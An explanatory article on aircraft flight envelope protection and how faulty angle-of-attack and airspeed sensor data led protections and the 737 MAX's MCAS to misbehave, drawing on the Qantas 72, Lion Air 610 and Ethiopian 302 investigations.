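# Flight envelope protection acting on faulty sensor data

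## How envelope protection works and what it needs to know

Flight envelope protection is flight-control logic that keeps an aircraft within set limits of angle of attack, speed, load and attitude, overriding the pilot if necessary. It came into wide use on airliners with the Airbus A320 in 1988. The A320 replaced the mechanical linkages of older aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces. Boeing's 777 and 787, Embraer's E-Jets and the Sukhoi Superjet also have protections. They are meant to prevent loss of control in flight, the largest contributor to fatal airline accidents. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), such accidents fell by 89% on the latest generations of aircraft with this equipment. That is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer aircraft differ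 from older ones in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the protections.

Envelope protection relies on an estimate of the aircraft's state, which the flight control computer and other computers derive from measurements by probes and vanes on the fuselage. If the estimate is wrong, logic meant to prevent a stall can push the nose down in level cruise or do nothing while the wing stalls.

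### Angle of attack and stall

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, the angle between the fuselage and the horizon. An aircraft climbing along a 7° path with its nose 10° up has an angle of attack of roughly 3°. If it sinks along a 15° path with its nose level, the angle of attack is roughly 15°, though the view from the cockpit looks normal. An Airbus A330 cruises at an angle of attack of 2 to 3° and seldom goes outside 1 to 10°.

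A larger angle of attack gives more lift, up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops, which is called a stall. Pilots recover by lowering the nose to reduce the angle, which can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

Airspeed is the figure pilots watch, and it is an imperfect guide to all this. Lift is

L = q · S · C_L

where S is the wing area, q is the dynamic pressure (half the air density times the square of the true airspeed) and C_L is the lift coefficient, which rises almost in proportion to the angle of attack until the stall. In steady flight the lift has to equal the weight times the load factor n, the number of g the aircraft is pulling. So the wing needs a coefficient of n · weight / (q · S). At one and the same airspeed, a heavier aircraft or a tighter turn demands a larger angle. A level turn at 60° of bank takes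 2 g, which doubles the required coefficient and raises the stall speed by the square root of two. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots with its wings level will stall at about 170 knots in that turn. A reading of 150 knots is comfortable in the first case and impossible to sustain in the second.

*A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014* (Campbell, 2019), a survey for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites a 1971 NASA study that found that angle of attack measures the stall margin directly, whatever the aircraft's weight, and responds to the controls faster than airspeed does. Airliners' computers use this angle, but their pilots rarely see it.

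The angle of attack alone is not enough, because the critical angle changes with the flaps and slats and falls as the aircraft nears the speed of sound. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that at high altitude, increasing the angle causes buffeting, and the angle at which the buffeting becomes intolerable decreases as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. Test pilots map that limit with the protections off, then tune the protections to it. The computer therefore needs an accurate Mach number, which comes from different probes, to judge whether even a correctly measured angle of attack is too high.

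Ice is worse because it changes the wing. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017) point out in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* that the usual limits are fixed in advance for a clean, undamaged aircraft. With ice on the wings, the true stall angle can be well below the programmed maximum, so the protection may act too late even if every sensor is correct.

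### From the vane to the elevator

The most detailed public account of the signal chain is *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the accident involving Qantas flight 72, an A330.

Envelope protection starts with a vane, a small winglet on a pivot that lines up with the passing air like a weathercock. The A330 has three, one on the left of the nose and two on the right. Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes, measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and static ports in the fuselage measure the pressure of the still air around it. The difference between the two pressures gives the airspeed.

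Most faults begin at the sensors outside the aircraft, which are exposed to the weather. An angle-of-attack vane can freeze in place. Raab and Fezans, in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, give three likely reasons for this: extreme icing, a pilot forgetting to switch on the probe heating, or a mistake during washing or painting. A vane can also have an offset, so that it follows the airflow but always reads several degrees wrong. After a bird strike, its reading may jump to a very high value. Ice in a pitot probe makes the airspeed reading wrong.

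A single faulty probe usually corrupts more than one value. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a faulty angle-of-attack vane on the 737 can lead to wrong airspeed and altitude on the displays and wrong inputs to the flight controls, because the avionics use angle of attack to calculate other quantities. Similarly, a blocked pitot probe can make the stall warning erratic even when every vane is working, because most airliners adjust the warning for Mach number. A pilot or engineer who wants to check airspeed against angle of attack therefore first needs to know how much each value depends on the other.

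The vane's signal goes to an air data unit, the computer that turns raw signals into airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. On Airbus aircraft, this unit shares a box, the ADIRU, with the inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion from accelerations and rotations. The A330 has three ADIRUs, each with its own vane and pitot probe. Each vane supplies two electrical outputs, and the air data unit proceeds only if they agree. This check catches an electrical fault but not a frozen vane, because both outputs then measure the same motionless shaft. The unit then corrects the angle for a 25° offset and for the flap and slat setting, and transmits the result 16 times a second.

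Every value leaves the unit with a label that identifies the quantity and a status field that marks it valid or invalid. If a unit detects its own failure, it flags the output as invalid or stops transmitting, and the receiving computers ignore it. Wrong data marked valid is harder to handle. The ATSB concluded that one unit on Qantas 72 had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The unit's output contained a series of spikes, which were brief false values between correct ones. The unit calculates nearly every air data value afresh, so a corrupted value does not affect the next, but it calculates inertial data from past values, so an error persists.

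The flight control computers receive the output of all three units. In 2008, the A330's computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a set threshold for more than one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, with no message to the crew. This method, called voting, works well when a single sensor fails suddenly and stays wrong. It works less well for other faults. An offset below the threshold is not rejected and has a small but permanent effect. A spike shorter than a second does not trigger rejection either, so the computers need another defense against it. Raab and Fezans note that a vane that freezes in cruise still matches the other vanes as long as the aircraft flies steadily. Its readings differ from theirs only when the angle changes, which may be when the aircraft needs protection.

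For most quantities, the A330 used the middle of the three measured values. For angle of attack, it used a compromise, the average of the readings from the left vane and one of the two right vanes. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, both right vanes can be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value would then come from one of them.

Each computer also checks itself for software bugs and processor failures. Its two channels run software written by separate teams, perform the same calculation, and compare results. But both channels use data from the same three air data units, so a false angle of attack leads both to the same wrong command, even if they calculate correctly.

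The control chain ends at the elevators and the horizontal stabilizer. The elevators are hinged surfaces on the tail that change pitch quickly. The stabilizer, the larger surface in front of them, sets the longer-term balance, or trim. The A330's elevators move up to 15° in the nose-down direction. In the conditions of the Qantas flight, angle-of-attack protection could command 4° of that, and a separate function, which counters a tendency of swept wings to pitch up at high speed, could add 6°. Together they could command 10°, or two-thirds of the available nose-down travel.

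### Normal, alternate and direct law

Airbus arranges its protections in three control modes. Normal law has all of them, alternate law has a reduced set, and direct law has none. In normal law, the sidestick ordinarily commands a blend of load factor and pitch rate. Once the angle of attack passes a first threshold, the stick's position commands an angle of attack instead, and pulling it fully back commands the programmed maximum. A function called alpha floor also adds engine thrust when the aircraft gets too slow.

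The limits below are those that Lombaerts and colleagues give for Airbus aircraft.

| Quantity | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Fixed maximum for each flap and slat setting | No hard limit; stall warning instead | No limit; stall warning |
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g, flaps and gear retracted | Limit remains | No limit |
| Bank | 67° | No limit | No limit |
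| Pitch | −15° to +30° | Limit lost or altered | No limit |
| High speed | Automatic nose-up command near maximum speed | Limit lost or altered | No limit |

Descriptions of alternate law vary a little. Lombaerts and colleagues say that only the load-factor limit remains, the ATSB says that some other protections continue under different logic, and Campbell describes a nose-down tendency at high angles that the pilot can override with the stick. All agree that the pilot can stall the aircraft.

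The change of law is itself a safety measure, because after certain failures the computers can no longer provide protection with the required reliability. According to Airbus, normal-law protections survive any single system failure but may be lost after several. On the A330, normal law gave way to alternate law if the angle of attack used in the calculation was implausible, meaning outside −10° to +30°. In normal law, the stall warning sounded only at 23°, a threshold set high to avoid nuisance alerts. In alternate law, the threshold was lower and depended on the flight conditions, and the warning sounded when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading reached it.

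Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells pilots who must avoid terrain or another aircraft to pull the stick fully back if necessary and rely on the protection. If a stall warning sounds, they must immediately do the opposite and start the stall recovery, because the aircraft may have dropped into a control law without protection, where pulling back can stall it.

### Hard and soft limits

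In normal law, Airbus aircraft have hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed no matter how much force they apply to the stick. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 describe a load-factor limit that the pilot cannot exceed "inadvertently or intentionally". Boeing uses soft limits on its fly-by-wire aircraft. On the 777, the control wheel becomes much heavier past a certain bank angle to warn the pilot, but the pilot can still bank further by turning it harder.

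The argument for hard limits, as Evans reported in *Safety in Avionics* (1999), is that they let pilots get the aircraft's full performance more consistently and with less risk of over-controlling. For example, a crew trying to clear a hillside in an unprotected aircraft has to pull until the stall warning and then hold the wing just short of the stall, in turbulence and probably while frightened. They could hit the hill by pulling too little or stall into it by pulling too much. With a hard limit, they pull the stick to the stop and the computer keeps the wing just short of the stall.

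Boeing gives more weight to situations that nobody foresaw. Designers set the limits years before a flight, and the pilot may have good reason to exceed one. Boeing therefore holds that the aircraft should make the pilot aware of the limit but let the pilot decide whether to exceed it.

Sensor faults sharpen the disagreement over hard and soft limits, which depends on whether the pilot or the system better knows the aircraft's state. Pilots have information that doesn't come from the vanes, including the horizon, the other instruments and the sensation of flight. With a soft limit, they can use that information to overrule a false reading, though doing so takes effort and attention. A hard limit can't be overruled, so it relies on earlier checks to catch bad data. But pilots can also be wrong, especially at night or in cloud, and a soft limit lets a disoriented pilot overpower a correct protection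 just as easily. Choosing between the two on these grounds requires an estimate of how often pilots and systems err, and most engineers would say they know of none.

[Correction to the sentence just above, which slipped into the first person and made an unsupported claim about engineers. It should read: "Neither philosophy wins on this ground without figures for how often sensors and pilots are each wrong."]

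The contrast is also less clear in practice. An Airbus crew that distrusts an air data unit can switch it off on the overhead panel, and the aircraft leaves normal law if enough units are off. Boeing's 737 MAX carried MCAS, software that trimmed the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack vane. Regulators still handle such functions case by case. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the A321neo XLR classify the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection and alpha floor as a "novel or unusual design feature" that the general rules do not adequately cover.

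### Protection as an action filter

Hard or soft, a protection is an action filter: a component that checks a proposed action against safety limits and passes, changes or blocks it. Lombaerts and colleagues build theirs as a separate stage of "pilot command filtering". In symbols,

u = F(u_p, x̂)

where u_p is the pilot's command, x̂ is the state estimate and u is the command that reaches the control surfaces. If u_p would keep the estimated state inside the envelope, F returns it unchanged. Otherwise F returns a permitted command, such as nose-down elevator. Control theorists construct filters of this kind with mathematical guarantees, for instance from barrier functions. The true state x appears nowhere in the formula, so whatever F guarantees, it guarantees for x̂. The guarantee carries over to the aircraft only as far as x̂ matches x and the limits match the wing.

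Faulty sensor data can cause two kinds of error. A false intervention occurs when the filter acts although the true state is safe. Suppose the filter's limit is 12° and angles of attack above it are dangerous. If an aircraft cruises at 3° with a vane that reads 10° too high, the filter receives 13° and pushes the nose down. A missed intervention occurs when the filter stays passive although the true state is dangerous. If the vane froze at 3° in cruise and the aircraft has since slowed, raising its true angle to 14°, the filter still receives 3° and lets the pilot keep pulling the nose up.

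Raising the limit to 16° would fix the first case, because 13° would no longer trigger the protection, but it would also let an aircraft with perfect sensors reach 16°. Moving the limit makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Only a better estimate reduces both.

Airliners spend nearly all their time at small angles of attack, so a vane that reads far too high causes trouble almost at once, but a vane stuck at a normal value can go unnoticed for hours.

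### How rare a failure has to be

Certification rules set a price on each kind of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions by their consequences and allows each category a maximum average probability per flight hour. The three serious categories are these:

| Category | Typical consequence | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
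| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A false intervention can do harm on its own, so if it could destroy the aircraft, its rate has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. A missed intervention does harm only when the aircraft is also approaching a stall, so the FAA judges a protection system's reliability together with the frequency of the event it guards against. For example, if a type of aircraft approaches a stall once in 100,000 hours and the protection is unavailable on one in 10,000 of those occasions, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation assumes that the two events are independent, but ice can make both more likely on the same flight by freezing a vane and lowering the stall angle.

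In addition to the numerical limits, a second rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Three vanes that freeze for the same reason therefore count as one failure, called a common-cause failure, and the probability calculation for voting among three sensors does not apply to them.

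The calculation accounts for pilots more crudely. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. The analysis may instead assume the crew will take the necessary actions, provided they can recognize the failure and the actions do not overload them.

Service experience can hardly test a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The ATSB put the combined record of the A330 and A340 at just over 28 million flight hours. At the catastrophic limit, the expected number of events in that time is 0.03. Even a record with no events would only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about one in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the permitted rate. The rest of the assurance has to come from analysis, above all from the claim that the sensors fail independently.

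## The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated nose-down trim

A protection is most vulnerable to faulty data when it relies on a single sensor. Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its nose-down trim software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), read only one of them on each flight. False readings from the vane in use began the sequences that ended in the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 off Java on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

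### A handling function

The fullest account of the software is in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the Lion Air crash. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. At high angles of attack, these housings produce some lift ahead of the wing, which tips the nose up, so the pilot needs less pull on the control column to raise it further. Certification rules require the pull to keep increasing with each extra g, so that pilots don't pull too hard by accident, and forbid the column from getting lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall.

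Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the new engines would probably spoil these characteristics, so the company changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS trimmed the stabilizer toward nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold the same angle and the column felt heavy again. Boeing also had a commercial reason for adding MCAS, which made the MAX handle so much like the previous generation, the 737 NG, that pilots moving to it needed no simulator training.

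By this description, MCAS was a handling function, not envelope protection. It was part of the Speed Trim System, an older 737 function that adjusts the stabilizer to help hold the speed, and it was meant to give the column a certain feel. Unlike the protection on an Airbus in normal law, MCAS did not enforce a maximum angle of attack. It only activated above a threshold, and a pilot who kept pulling back hard enough could still stall the aircraft.

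MCAS left the pilot's command to the elevators unchanged and sent a second command, computed from the state estimate, to the stabilizer, so it was not an action filter in the strict sense. When the estimate was false, the stabilizer pushed the nose down while the elevators, following the pilot's command, pushed it up.

Even if MCAS is not labelled an envelope protection, it depended on its sensor in the same way. It compared the sensed angle of attack with a threshold and pushed the nose down when the angle was above it, regardless of what the pilot was doing with the column. A false intervention by MCAS was therefore as dangerous as one by a true protection. A missed intervention was much less dangerous, because the column would only have felt lighter than the rules allow and the separate stall warning would still have worked. This difference is an argument for shutting such a function off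 at the first sign of bad data.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the 2012 design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6°. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low Mach numbers, tapering to 0.65° at high ones, because flight tests had shown that the MAX needed more nose-down trim near a slow, wings-level stall. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect. The stabilizer can move 4.2° nose-down from neutral, and a single MCAS command could now use about 60% of that travel, up from 14%. Because MCAS now worked at low Mach numbers, it could also act minutes after takeoff, near the ground.

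KNKT reports that the stabilizer moved 0.81° in three seconds, or 0.27° per second. At that rate, it took a little over two seconds to reach the original limit of 0.6° and more than nine to reach the new limit of 2.5°. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in three seconds. An activation would have ended before then under the original limit, but under the new one, how far the stabilizer moved depended on how quickly the pilot reacted.

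### What started MCAS and what stopped it

MCAS activated when the aircraft was in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number. Only one of the 737 MAX's two flight control computers, the master, ran MCAS on a given flight. Each computer took its angle of attack from the vane on its own side of the aircraft. The left computer became the master at power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Neither computer checked its vane's reading against the other vane's before activating MCAS.

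Once active, MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. In a real high-angle maneuver, the angle would soon fall, and MCAS would then return the stabilizer to its previous position. With a vane stuck on a high reading, the measured angle never fell, so the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had put it.

Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset MCAS. If the sensed angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS issued a new command, with its size based on the angle and Mach number at that moment. It did not account for how far it had already moved the stabilizer, because the designers had assumed that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral.

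A pilot who never touched the trim switches would therefore have faced only one activation, of up to 2.5°. KNKT lists this as one of three ways to handle the nose-down trim, along with trimming back completely each time and cutting off the motor. A pilot who trimmed back a little, as is natural when the column is heavy, got another activation.

A pilot's instinctive response, pulling back on the column, moved the elevators but did not stop MCAS from trimming the stabilizer nose-down. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped a runaway nose-down trim because switches under the column cut the electrical signal to the trim motor whenever the stabilizer was moving against the pilot's pull. MCAS could not work with that safeguard in place, because it was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Boeing therefore modified the switching module on the first officer's side to disable the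 cutoff while MCAS was active.

MCAS stayed off when the flaps were extended or the autopilot was engaged. Pilots could shut it down directly only with the two guarded STAB TRIM switches behind the thrust levers. Moving either switch to CUTOUT removed power from the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to trim by hand, using a wheel on each side of the center console.

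### How partial corrections add up

The cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position in one-degree units. Zero is full nose-down, 4 is neutral, and higher numbers are more nose-up. Both accident aircraft took off with settings between 5 and 7.

Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer by a degrees each time and the pilot then trims back a fraction r of that movement. Just after the nth activation, the stabilizer has moved nose-down by

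a · [n − (n − 1) · r]

from where it began. With the full 2.5° per activation and a starting point of 5 units, it reaches the stop when the bracket equals 2, which happens at n = (2 − r) / (1 − r).

The time this takes depends on how fast the pilots can trim. At one point in the Lion Air recording, MCAS ran for six seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.19 to 4.67 units. The captain needed eight seconds on the switch to bring it back to 6.27. His trim moved the stabilizer at about 0.2 units per second, so undoing the MCAS input took longer than the input itself. The following figures use that rate and the five-second pause.

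| Share trimmed back each time | Net movement per cycle | Activations until the stop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.5° | 2 | 24 seconds |
| Half | 1.25° | 3 | 50 seconds |
| 80% | 0.5° | 6 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 0.25° | 11 | 4½ minutes |
| All | 0 | Never | |

This is a worst case because it assumes that the pilot waits for each activation to finish. A pilot who interrupts early has less to undo, and each command is smaller at higher Mach numbers. But the aircraft becomes unmanageable well before the stabilizer reaches the stop. Pilots must pull back on the column so that the elevators counter the stabilizer's nose-down setting, and the force needed grows until they are not strong enough. In simulator trials for the Indonesian investigation, one participant called the column "too heavy" after two full activations with no trimming in between.

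The table also shows that a nearly adequate correction can be misleading. A pilot who reverses 90% of each trim movement would feel in control for several minutes, although the column would get a little heavier each time.

### The replacement vane

The Lion Air aircraft had been in service with the airline for less than three months when, on October 26, 2018, warning flags replaced the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display during a flight from Tianjin to Manado. The flags reappeared on later flights. They were caused by a fault in the left angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor had two resolvers, which convert the angle of the vane's shaft into an electrical signal, and one of them became unreliable in the cold. The air data computer detected the bad signal and marked its own output invalid, so the captain saw flags instead of false numbers.

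On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor, and the flags disappeared. But the replacement read about 21° too high, and the computers accepted its signal as valid.

The error most likely originated at Xtra Aerospace, a workshop in the United States that had repaired the replacement sensor in November 2017. The workshop measured the resolvers' angles with an instrument that, in relative mode, subtracted a stored offset from every angle it displayed. If a technician left it in that mode, the display could show the correct 45° for both resolvers while both were wrong by the stored offset. Investigators reproduced the mistake on a similar sensor with an arbitrary offset of 25°. Both resolvers had the same error across the vane's whole range, and the sensor passed the tests for return to service. Comparing the two resolvers would not have exposed the fault, just as it does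 not expose a frozen vane.

The sensor had to pass one more test before the next flight. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture and used the permitted alternative, moving the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and reading the angles from a computer on board. He said the result was satisfactory but did not record the values. The photographs he later gave to the investigators as evidence came from another aircraft. When American investigators and Boeing repeated the procedure on a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33°, the sensor clearly failed and an error message appeared. KNKT concluded that the test should also have detected an error of 21°, but could not establish whether the engineer had carried it out properly.

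The aircraft had the information needed to find the fault. Boeing's design called for an AOA DISAGREE message whenever the two vanes' readings differed by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. By mistake, the display software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had bought, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a software update in 2020.

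### The flight that survived

On the evening of October 28, Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta with 182 passengers. As soon as the plane was airborne, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the remaining 96 minutes of the flight. At about 400 feet the captain saw a warning that the two airspeed displays disagreed. He held the pitch at 15° and left the thrust at its takeoff setting. He compared the two pilots' displays, judged that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. He checked the displays against the standby instrument only after handing over control, and it confirmed his judgment.

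After the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim the nose down. An off-duty Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and after three rounds of automatic trim he said it was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed the stabilizer moving without any command from the crew and took it for a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction for which 737 pilots memorize a procedure. He moved the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT. A few minutes later he returned them to normal, but the nose-down trim resumed almost at once, so he moved them back to CUTOUT and left them there. The first officer trimmed by hand with the wheel for the rest of the flight.

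The crew reached this solution after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations. They had some advantages over the next crew. The captain had talked to the engineer about the new sensor, so he had reason to suspect his own instruments, and a third pilot was free to watch what the aircraft was doing.

Little of this experience reached anyone else. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He did not mention the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which he regarded as a result of those problems. In a separate safety report, he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". He filed it outside office hours, and the airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed into the sea.

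Which vane MCAS used depended partly on chance. It must have used the left vane on flight 043, since only that one was wrong. Had the aircraft stayed powered overnight, the alternation would have switched the next flight to the right-hand computer, which had a correct reading. The captain's stick shaker would still have activated and his speed readings would still have been false, but MCAS would have stayed inactive. Instead, powering up the aircraft in the morning made the left computer the master again.

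### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 06:20 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Soon after takeoff, the captain's speed display read 9 knots lower than the first officer's, and their altitude displays differed by 230 feet. Neither pilot identified which display was right.

The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, but this was not an independent check because the radar screen showed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder. That altitude came from the same air data the pilots were trying to verify.

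At 06:22:33 the flaps reached the retracted position, and within seconds MCAS had moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The aircraft dropped about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps again and trimmed nose-up. Extending the flaps was the right move, since it disabled MCAS, but the crew had no way of knowing that because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training. For the next two and a half minutes, the only automatic adjustments were short ones from the ordinary speed trim system, which may have made it harder to recognize that the larger ones came from a different system, MCAS.

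Then the flaps went up a second time. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this, so the reason is unknown. Starting at 06:25:27, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, about every 15 seconds on average. Each time, the crew, mostly the captain, interrupted it and trimmed back. The stabilizer usually returned to more than 5 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. The captain was close to the bottom row of the table above. He could have continued for some time, but the work kept him from looking for the cause.

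The first officer was also busy. He had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then spent most of the remaining time reading it aloud. It dealt with the false speeds but did not lead the pilots to the cutout switches. Meanwhile, controllers repeatedly gave the flight new headings because the crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency. The noise of the stick shaker may have covered the sound of the trim wheels turning beside the pilots' knees.

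The stabilizer stopped moving when a pilot used the trim switch, stayed still for five seconds and then started again, so it did not look like the continuous runaway described in the training manuals.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. He did not mention that he had been trimming nose-up every few seconds, and the first officer, occupied with the checklist, had probably not noticed. The stabilizer then stood at 5.4 units. KNKT records what happened to it in the last minute:

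| Time | MCAS, nose-down | First officer's trim, nose-up | Lowest setting recorded | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | | | |

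Before the final activation, MCAS had trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer had trimmed it up for 10. He was countering the nose-down movement mainly by pulling back on the column, as pilots do when it suddenly becomes heavy, and used the trim switch only briefly. Each brief press reset MCAS. When the stabilizer reached about 1.5 units, the aircraft entered a steep descent that the elevators could not stop. The pull on the column exceeded 100 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for short periods with both hands. The aircraft hit the water at about 06:32, and everyone on board died.

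Two consecutive flights had the same sensor offset and the same software, but only the second crashed. The decisive difference was that the first crew, after a delay, connected the trim wheel's movement to a procedure they knew. The captain of flight 610 showed that a crew could survive without that diagnosis, but only while the pilot flying fully corrected the trim each time.

### Ethiopian 302

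After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. The crew of Ethiopian 302 cut off the trim motor, but the aircraft still crashed. The timings and readings below come from the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

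Both vanes worked normally during the takeoff roll. Just after liftoff, the left one's reading dipped to 11.1°, rose to 35.7° and then jumped to 74.5° in three-quarters of a second. The right vane never showed more than 15.3°. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude displays began to read too low.

The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, which kept MCAS off. But a computer calculated the lowest safe speed from the left vane's false reading, and the result was higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed. After 32 seconds, with the aircraft descending at about 1,400 feet per minute, the autopilot disconnected. The crew had meanwhile begun to retract the flaps.

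Four seconds later the flaps were up, and MCAS ran for nine seconds. The stabilizer moved from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the full 2.5°. The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force and trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS started again and ran for about seven seconds, which at the usual rate would have taken the stabilizer to roughly 0.4 units. The captain trimmed nose-up for nine seconds and brought it back to 2.3 units. The first officer then twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed.

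All this took 38 seconds, far less time than the crew of flight 043 had needed. MCAS issued its next command five seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move.

The cutout switches left the stabilizer fixed at 2.3 units, less than half its takeoff setting of 5.6. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the crew could no longer use the electric motor to correct it. The aircraft was also flying fast because the engines had stayed near takeoff thrust and nobody pulled the thrust levers back. The automatic throttle depended on airspeed readings that now disagreed, and it had stopped receiving valid commands without an explicit warning to the crew. The correct airspeed reading, on the first officer's side, was 332 knots at the cutout, passed the 340-knot limit 43 seconds later and settled between 360 and 375 knots.

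KNKT, summarizing the preliminary Ethiopian findings, reports that the crew found the manual trim was not working. The manual trim wheels move the stabilizer through cables and a screw, against the air loads on the tail. Those loads are heavy when the stabilizer is set nose-down and the pilots are holding the elevators nose-up, and they grow with dynamic pressure. That pressure nearly doubled as the aircraft accelerated from 267 knots at the first activation to about 370 knots. Pilots can reduce the load on the screw by relaxing their pull on the column, but that lets the nose drop, and the aircraft was only 1,500 feet above the airfield at the cutout.

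So the pilots held the column, and for two and a half minutes the recorded forces varied between 80 and 110 pounds. The certification limit for prolonged use is 10 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when one stopped. The aircraft climbed overall, but at times it sank at 2,500 feet per minute.

A little over three minutes after the first activation, electric trim commands reached the stabilizer again, so the crew must have switched the motor back on. Nothing else on board was strong enough to move the stabilizer at that speed. They trimmed only briefly, and the setting was still 2.3 units when they stopped. Five seconds later, MCAS ran for about five seconds and lowered the setting to 1 unit. As the movement ended, the pull on the column eased from 100 to 78 pounds, and within three and a half seconds the nose went from slightly above the horizon to almost 8° below it.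 The pilots pulled again, with up to 110 pounds, but the dive steepened to more than 40° at about 500 knots, and all 157 people on board died.

A computer could have detected the vane failure on Ethiopian 302 without a second sensor, because an airliner that has just made a normal takeoff cannot be flying at an angle of attack of 74.5°. A plausibility limit like the A330's 30° would have kept MCAS passive on that flight, but it would not have been enough for Lion Air 610. At one point, Lion Air 610's true angle was about −3° and the faulty vane read 18°, a believable reading for an aircraft close to a stall. To reject it, the computer had to compare the vane with another source, such as the second vane on the opposite side of the nose.

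### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators focused entirely on MCAS as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart, the BEA, each published objections. Both had taken part in the investigation, and the BEA had read out the flight recorders. The NTSB said it took this unusual step because the Ethiopian bureau had left its comments out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

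The Ethiopian bureau attributed the false readings to electrical problems that had existed since the aircraft's production and had made the sensor's heater fail. But the American NTSB (2023) concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and broken it off.

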